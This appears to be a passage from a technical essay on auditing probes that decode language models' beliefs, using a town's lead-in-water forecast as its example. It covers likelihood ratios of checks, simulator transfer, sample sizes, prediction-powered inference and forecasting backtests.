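Solutions with correct answers passed the check 54.5% of the time and those with incorrect answers 16.4% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is about 3.3. Before the check, 31.6% of the answers were correct, or odds of 268 to 579. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio and converting the result to a probability gives 60.6%, the same as the share of passing solutions that were correct (146 of 241).

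The ratio depends on the kind of mistake. Of the 180 solutions that carried out a wrong plan without arithmetic errors, 40 passed, so the ratio for that mistake is about 2.5. It is about 3.6 for misread questions and 4.3 for the remaining mistakes. A model that repeats the same wrong method on the changed question will pass, because the formula describes its method correctly. These counts therefore concern the accuracy question, while for the attribution question such a pass could be the right result.

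Even a long list of checks can miss an error with a hidden cause. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (Iyer, 2026) studied models that forecast sales and estimate how much of a forecast comes from planned promotions and price cuts. Iyer generated the sales data and so knew the true effects. In one version of the data, promotions happened at random. In another, merchants scheduled them for weeks when demand was already high, but the models had no direct measure of demand.

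In that second version, all three copies of the main model overstated the added sales by 33% to 40%. They still passed checks that the parts of each forecast added up, that the copies agreed with one another, that deeper price cuts did not lower the forecast, and that the forecasts fitted actual sales. They also agreed with a different type of model, which had made a similar mistake. When promotions were random, all three copies had passed the same checks with much smaller errors. As far as three copies can show, a model was about as likely to pass these checks with this kind of error as without it, which means passing had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

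Another check scrambled parts of the network to see whether the explanations changed, but it failed some sound models and passed some that Iyer had deliberately broken. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a similar problem with a measurement that scored a known signal lower than a random direction, so a null result from it was uninformative. Researchers should therefore count how often a check passes right readings as well as how often it passes wrong ones.

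The same method can grade checks on probes. Researchers could simulate many towns' water networks and write documents about each one. They would build one reader that tracks the model's belief, using towns where the model's predictions and choices leave little doubt about what it expects. They would deliberately train another reader on the verdicts of a judge who sees less than the model. Then they could run every check on 100 readings from each, choosing towns where the judge and the model disagree. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

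| Check | Belief readings that pass | Judge readings that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 95 | 93 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 80 | 76 | 1.05 |
| Steering | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
| Agreement with a reader trained on planted beliefs | 85 | 40 | 2.1 |
| All four | 20 | 9 | 2.2 |

Multiplying the first four ratios gives about 2.9, but this assumes the checks are independent. The bottom row avoids that assumption by counting the readings that passed all four. By that count, passing every check would raise the probability that a reading is correct from 50% to 69%. The count of 9 is small enough for luck to matter. Even a check that stopped all 40 wrong readings in a trial could have a true false-pass rate of about 7%.

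### Whether the counts apply outside the simulator

To use such a ratio for the real town, the auditor has to assume that right and wrong readings would pass there about as often as in the simulator. One reason to doubt this is that variables are cleaner in a simulator, where an agent either has a key or doesn't. In the town, "lead will rise" could refer to an average, the worst tap or the next test, and a model may have no single representation for all of them.

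Training data is also more plentiful in simulated domains. The numbers-game model learned from nearly 8 million worked examples, and the models in the hidden-state study processed thousands of letters from a process before the researchers read their beliefs. The town's model had far fewer comparable changes to water treatment to learn from, so its belief may be weaker and harder to read.

Most simulated domains also contain no human opinion for a model to imitate. For example, nobody has published views on which hidden state emitted the letter F. A low false-pass rate in such a domain therefore doesn't help rule out the possibility that a probe tracks a competent engineer's verdict rather than the model's belief, which was the hardest rival explanation to exclude with the other checks.

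Some evidence suggests that checks can work on artificial tasks but fail on more realistic ones. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) steered models towards values decoded by a probe and, as a control, towards wrong values. The wrong values did harm in all 18 runs on synthetic tasks, as they should. On real Python programs, steering towards wrong values also repaired some errors, so the control no longer separated good readings from bad ones.

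One difficulty is that the correct value may already appear in the program's text. In another task, where objects moved between boxes, probes recovered an object's original location with 54% to 87% accuracy, but its current location with at most 29%. They were mostly reading the location stated in the prompt rather than the current one. The council's documents could cause the same mistake. Real programs also depend on random choices and replies from other systems, as *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out, so even a model that understands the code may have to track several possibilities.

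Doubt about whether the counts apply to a new problem limits how informative any check can be. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that Hegde's rates apply, and that otherwise wrong answers would pass as often as right ones. The expected false-pass rate is then (0.7 × 0.164) + (0.3 × 0.545), or about 28%, and the ratio of the pass rate for right answers to that for wrong ones falls from 3.3 to 2.0. With even prior odds, a pass would raise the probability that the answer is right to 66% instead of 77%. Even if no wrong answer passed in the simulator, the 30% doubt would limit the ratio to 1/0.3, which is again about 3.3. Beyond some point, testing whether the rates apply is more useful than making the simulated results more precise.

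Researchers could hide part of the simulator from the evaluator. In simulated towns, for example, the model could receive raw measurements of acidity and flow while the people who judge its advice receive only a summary. The judges' verdict could then differ from the model's belief. Researchers could also hide a variable from themselves until they have chosen the checks and thresholds. Otherwise they might design the checks around the one failure they know is there.

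Another way is to change the simulator and see whether the counts change. Iyer regenerated the store data with eight combinations of settings, and the main model overstated the effects of promotions and price cuts by 23% to 42% across them. The checks the researchers could run gave the same pattern of passes each time. An auditor could use the worst false-pass rate from many simulated towns instead of the average. Predicting the rate in a less artificial domain before measuring it would be even more convincing, for example by using grid worlds to predict the result for real programs.

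A check that works on generated data can still be hard to confirm on real data. In Iyer's generated data, a comparison with measured price effects exposed an error that the other checks had missed. In records from a real supermarket chain, the estimated effect was −0.33, but the same method gave −0.26 for dates on which no price change had begun. These data were too noisy to confirm that the comparison would work on them.

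### The town's pipes and people

For the town, the auditor can start by splitting the forecast into parts. A network model can estimate how long water will stand in each pipe and how the new chemical will affect corrosion. How much lead people drink also depends on whether residents run their taps, whether the council adjusts the dose and how quickly anyone replaces the worst pipes. A decoded belief about corrosion is therefore easier to check than one about how much lead people will drink.

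When the documents change, the simulator also shows how far the probability of a rise should move, as well as in which direction. Suppose lead rises in 30% of simulations when the share of lead pipes is 20%, and in 70% when the share is 60%. If the decoded probability moves from 35% to 65%, it fits the simulator well. If it moves from 50% to 52%, the direction is right but the reader or the model is missing most of the effect.

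People's responses still matter, but the auditor can run the simulator under different assumptions about them. Lead might rise in 90% of simulations when residents don't run their taps and in 40% when they do. If those two cases cover what residents might do and the rest of the simulator is right, the overall probability must lie between 40% and 90%. A decoded probability of 95% would then show a mistake in the reader, the model or the simulator. Decoded probabilities of 50% and 70% would both be consistent with the simulations, and the auditor couldn't use the simulator to choose between them without knowing how residents will behave.

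## Spot checks against real outcomes

The town may have to wait a year to learn whether its lead level has risen, but other beliefs decoded by the same reader can be checked sooner. In a *held-out* check, an evaluator knows the answers and keeps them from anyone who trains or adjusts the reader. The evaluator can also get answers by waiting for events or paying for laboratory tests.

Spot checks against real outcomes test whether decoded beliefs are true more directly than any other substitute for a rules engine, because they compare those beliefs with the world. Their results hold only for the kind of belief that the auditor sampled. They also provide little evidence about attribution, because they cannot distinguish between two explanations that agree on every answerable question.

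### How much a sample can show

Suppose the auditor checks 300 decoded beliefs chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if *n* checks find no errors, the rate is below 3/*n* at the same confidence level. With 30 checks, the upper limit is nearly 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks.

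If 95 of 100 checked beliefs are correct, the 95% range for the reader's accuracy is about 89% to 98%. With 1,000 checks and the same success rate, the range would narrow to roughly 93.5% to 96%.

These figures apply only if the checks are independent. If the 300 beliefs were ten from each of 30 towns, and errors within a town had a correlation of 0.5, each group of ten would count as only 1.8 independent checks, and the whole sample as about 55. Finding no errors would then put the error rate below about 5% instead of 1%.

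### Rare harms and false alarms

Accuracy can also mislead when the harm is rare. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are harmful, and a reader raises an alarm for 95% of the harmful ones and stays silent for 95% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 actions, this is what happens:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

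Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by its likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.05 = 19, but those odds start at 1 to 99, so they rise only to 19 to 99. If the reader raised no alarm for 99% of harmless actions, 49% of its alarms would be correct. At 99.9%, 91% would be correct.

A reader may still be useful even if most of its alarms are false. The auditor would find 95 of the 100 harmful actions by looking more closely at 590 actions instead of 10,000. But canceling every action that set off an alarm would be a mistake.

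A random sample is a poor test of such a reader, since 300 actions would include only about three harmful ones. A reader that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time. The auditor should therefore sample actions that raised an alarm separately from those that didn't. Missed harms are the hardest to measure, because 300 random actions from the second group would probably include none of the five harms the reader missed. Testing the reader on a collection of past incidents is an easier way to find out how many harms it misses.

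The share of actions that set off an alarm, 5.9% here, is also a bad estimate of the share that are harmful. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relationship for an automated judge with known error rates:

alarm rate = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × harm rate

With the numbers above, this is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.059. An auditor can run the formula backwards to estimate the harm rate, but small mistakes in the error rates can change the estimate substantially. If 8% of actions set off an alarm, the estimated harm rate is 3.3% with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but 2.2% with a false-alarm rate of 6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a correction may not hold equally well for different models, so the auditor would need to recheck the error rates after the town changed its model.

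### Correcting many readings with a few outcomes

A few outcomes can also correct an estimate based on thousands of unverified readings. Suppose a neighbouring town has already switched to the new chemical. For each home there, the reader decodes the model's probability that the tap water contains too much lead. The council tests 200 randomly chosen homes. The readings average 0.20 in the 10,000 untested homes and 0.21 in the tested ones, but only 28 of the tested homes, or 14%, have too much lead.

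If the auditor relied on the readings alone, the estimate of 20% would include the reader's bias. Using only the tests would waste whatever the readings get right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

estimate = average reading in untested homes − average of (reading − outcome) in tested homes

The tested homes show that the readings run 0.07 too high, so the estimate is 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13. The 95% interval around it is

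±1.96 × √(variance of (reading − outcome)/*n* + variance of readings/*N*),

where *n* is the number of tested homes and *N* the number of untested ones. If the variances are 0.06 and 0.05, the result is 13%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. The tests alone give 14%, give or take 4.8 points, and the council would have to test about 395 homes to match the combined estimate. (The figures are invented.)

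*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the interval remains valid even when the readings are poor, although poor readings don't narrow it. They can make it wider than the interval from tests alone, and *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight that reduces their influence. The tested homes must be kept out of the reader's training data. Otherwise, the reader's errors on them would look too small, and the interval would be too narrow.

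The corrected figure describes the homes as a group. It doesn't show which readings are wrong, and the auditor can't use it to verify any one forecast about their own town.

### Choosing which outcomes to pay for

An auditor learns little from testing a home if the reader is confident and right about it. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, therefore collect more outcomes where a predictor is uncertain. For yes-or-no outcomes, they measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A home with a reading of 0.5 scores 1 and a home with a reading of 0.02 scores 0.04, so the first is 25 times as likely to be tested. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each error by the home's chance of being tested. In their experiments, the method could work with over 80% fewer outcomes than a classical estimate needs.

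How many tests this saves depends on whether the reader's uncertainty is highest where it is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the reader gives a home a very low probability of having lead, so the auditor gives it a 1% chance of a test, and the test finds lead. That home counts as 100 homes and moves the estimate for 10,000 homes by one percentage point. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show this problem with survey data on a presidential candidate's approval. With a predictor trained on little data, choosing people by its uncertainty gave noisier results than choosing them at random. They propose mixing the two approaches, with more random sampling when the uncertainty scores are poor. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, instead learn from data how to turn such scores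 into a sampling plan.

An auditor of decoded beliefs has a particular reason to keep many random checks, because confident mistakes are the most likely to mislead the council. It is also worth paying to check some homes where the readings and the engineers disagree, since those checks can show whether the reader is just tracking the engineers' verdict.

### Beliefs that resolve too late

A claim *resolves* when observation can settle it. A forecast about next month's tap tests resolves soon and in public, while one about children's health may take decades. Suppose 20% of decoded beliefs resolve within a year, and the reader is right about 90% of those but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 66%, but an estimate based only on first-year checks would be about 90%.

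*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that models' forecasting ability varies greatly with what people ask and how they ask it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a forecasting model news articles with each question. It was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. Checks on well-documented events would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy about a town whose pipes nobody has recorded.

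The auditor can limit this problem by drawing the random sample first and keeping the unresolved beliefs in the count. If 40 of 100 sampled beliefs resolve within a year and 36 of those are right, the accuracy of the whole sample is between 36% and 96%. The range is wide because 60 outcomes are still unknown. Paying to settle some of them, perhaps by digging up pipes, would narrow it. For the rest, coherence scores may give an early hint of accuracy, and results from easy questions may or may not carry over.

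### One outcome and a probability

Suppose the model gives lead a 70% chance of rising, and it doesn't rise. The forecast may still have been reasonable, since an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Even ten outcomes leave a lot of room for luck. If the events given a 70% chance have a true rate of 70%, five or fewer of ten will happen about 15% of the time. If their true rate is 50%, seven or more will happen about 17% of the time. The two rates are much easier to tell apart with 100 outcomes, because between 61 and 79 events should happen at a 70% rate and between 40 and 60 at a 50% rate.

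Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that comparable events are also sparse. No town will change its water treatment 100 times, so the auditor has to pool forecasts about different towns and perhaps different chemicals.

The scoring rule matters too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, for which Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. If they are scored only on whether they name the correct outcome, both predict that the event will happen and are right 60% of the time. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

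An average Brier score can hide skill at forecasting rare harms. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate and 50 with a 50% base rate. Someone who forecasts the rare events perfectly but gives the base rate for the others scores 0.125. Someone who gives the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others gets a better score, about 0.10. The first forecaster might be far more valuable to a council worried about lead. The auditor should score rare harms separately and compare each group with a forecaster who always gives the base rate, a comparison that *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also makes for questions from a prediction market.

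### Warnings that prevent their own test

When a council heeds a warning and drops its plan, no one can check whether the warning was right. These missing outcomes distort the record of any reader that people trust. Suppose a reader produces warnings about 100 plans, and lead would rise under 64 of them. Councils drop 80 of the plans, including 60 of those 64. Lead then rises in 4 of the 20 towns that go ahead, so the warnings seem to be right 20% of the time when the true figure is 64%.

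A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Lee and colleagues list such self-fulfilling predictions among the problems that AI forecasters could cause. For example, a warning about lead could prompt residents to test more taps and find lead that was already there.

One remedy is to compare the town with similar towns that went ahead. The comparison's reliability depends on how well the towns match, because councils may go ahead where they know their pipes are sound. Iyer's sales models had a similar problem when merchants scheduled promotions for weeks with high demand.

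If a council plans to change the whole town's water anyway, it could remove that bias by drawing lots to decide which districts change first, then comparing them with the others in the meantime. Few people would accept a lottery if the decoded forecast included serious poisoning, so this works best for mild or reversible effects. The council could instead run the treated water through old pipes taken from the ground. This exposes nobody to lead, but it tests only the corrosion part of the forecast, not how residents or the council would respond.

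The auditor could also seal some readings, recording what the reader decodes about decisions that councils are making without it and opening the records only after the outcomes are known. Because nobody acts on a sealed reading, it can't prevent the outcome. The auditor would need to set a rule in advance for breaking the seal when a reading points to grave danger.

### Backtests and what leaks into them

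A *backtest* avoids waiting for outcomes by asking a model to forecast events that have already happened, using only information available beforehand. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can still leak to the model.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model with access to the test date, 2025, can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could not yet have resolved to "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for this kind of reason. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test.

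Search engines also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date became associated with US politics only in 2021. Pages may carry the wrong date, and today's search engines rank old pages using what people have found important since.

A model may contain information about events after its official cut-off date. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 returned no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave its cut-off as November, it returned the date of the meeting, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

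This last leak is a particular problem for decoded beliefs, because a model's answers may omit an event that its activations still reflect. A reader could then decode a memory and present it as a forecast. Asking the model what it knows would not rule this out. Events from after the model's release, or at least several months after its stated cut-off, are safer to use. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes measuring the leakage and adjusting scores for it.

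### Live forecasting tests

The cleanest test is to record forecasts before anyone knows the answers. Yang and colleagues do this in Prophet Arena, which takes 20 new events a day from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. Every model gets the same news and market prices and gives its probabilities at scheduled times. Prophet Arena scores these forecasts once the events resolve.

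By October 2025 they had 1,367 resolved events. They left out forecasts made within three hours of resolution, because by then success depends mostly on having the latest news. They also scored the market's own prices to show how predictable each event was. GPT-5, the best of the five models they highlight, had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market, a gap well within the margin of error. All five models' stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies better than the market's did. But 76% of the events were about sport, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence about water treatment.

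Metaculus, a forecasting website, also scores forecasts after short waits. Its spring 2026 tournament ran from January to mid-April, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May.

*ForecastBench* (2024) handles delay differently, by scoring resolved market questions against the outcomes and unresolved ones against a human crowd's forecasts. This gives an early score, but it would be a poor choice for the auditor because a reader that tracked human opinion instead of the model's belief would score very well.

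In a small company study with a longer wait, Soru and Marshall (2025), *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, generated forecasts on 15 topics in February 2024 and checked them that October. They averaged all the probabilities the model might have written, weighted by how likely it was to write each one, rather than using only the one it wrote. This is a step from stated towards decoded forecasts. After they used half of the outcomes to adjust the forecasts, the Brier score on the other 72 events was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. However, the test wasn't fully live, because the probabilities came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released only in May 2024.

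### Scoring decoded forecasts

Sarfati and colleagues come closest to what the auditor needs. They trained probes on a small forecasting model's activations to predict whether its answer to a question about the news would turn out correct. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence on 302 held-out questions, with ten attempts at each.

The probe and the model's stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe kept its advantage on sports questions and on questions from a different news source, though its average gap rose to 0.140 on the latter.

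Decoding may explain less of the improvement than it seems, because the researchers trained the probe on thousands of outcomes but didn't adjust the stated confidence. They did adjust it in a separate experiment on maths problems. In the one model where they compared the two, the adjusted confidence had a smaller gap (0.125) than the probe (0.143), though the probe was still better at ranking. A small gap also doesn't require telling likely successes from likely failures, since a probe that always gave the average success rate would have almost no gap.

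There is some evidence that the probe follows the model's forecast. When the researchers removed a news article or added a false one, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. In 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time.

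Even so, the probe decodes something like "my answer will prove right", which is different from "lead will rise". The questions also came from a fixed set whose outcomes were already known. No published study appears to have decoded beliefs about the consequences of an action, recorded them in advance and scored them as the outcomes arrived. Other work on decoded predictions measures something different. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), for example, uses a model's activations to decode the number it is about to predict, then scores the result against the model's own output. This helps with attribution but doesn't test whether the prediction is accurate.

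### When the experts are wrong

An auditor who can't wait for an outcome might pay experts for a verdict instead, but experts' verdicts can be wrong too. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of research calculations in theoretical physics, the researchers at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. They then rechecked these cases with the experts who had supplied the solutions and found subtle errors in those solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert questions. Of 99 physics questions reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

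Suppose experts are wrong about 5% of 300 beliefs. Scored against their labels, a perfect reader would appear to make 15 mistakes, while a reader that tracked the experts' opinions would appear to make none. Expert labels can therefore favour the rival explanation that the other checks struggled to exclude. Real outcomes don't have this bias, but records of them can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for automated searches used to determine how forecasting questions resolved. A single tap water sample can easily miss lead.

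*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into mistakes by the model, mistakes by the grader and faults in the question or its reference answer. The auditor could sort failed readings the same way. But if the experts re-examine only the readings they marked wrong, the reader's score can rise but not fall. They should also re-examine some they marked right, without knowing which are which.

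### From the sample to the town

Suppose the auditor finds 50 past changes to water treatment for which the reader decodes a probability of about 0.8 that lead will rise, and lead rose after 40 of them. The true rate of lead increases for such readings is then probably between 67% and 89%. If the town is like the others, 80% is a reasonable forecast, whether or not the model holds the belief.

The town may differ from the others, because towns with records good enough to study may also have better-documented pipes. If the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the reading is worthless here, and lead rises after 30% of all such changes, the forecast falls to (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.3), or 65%. As with simulated towns, more of the same data would not remove that doubt, so ten outcomes from towns with poor records could help the council more than another 500 from towns with good ones.
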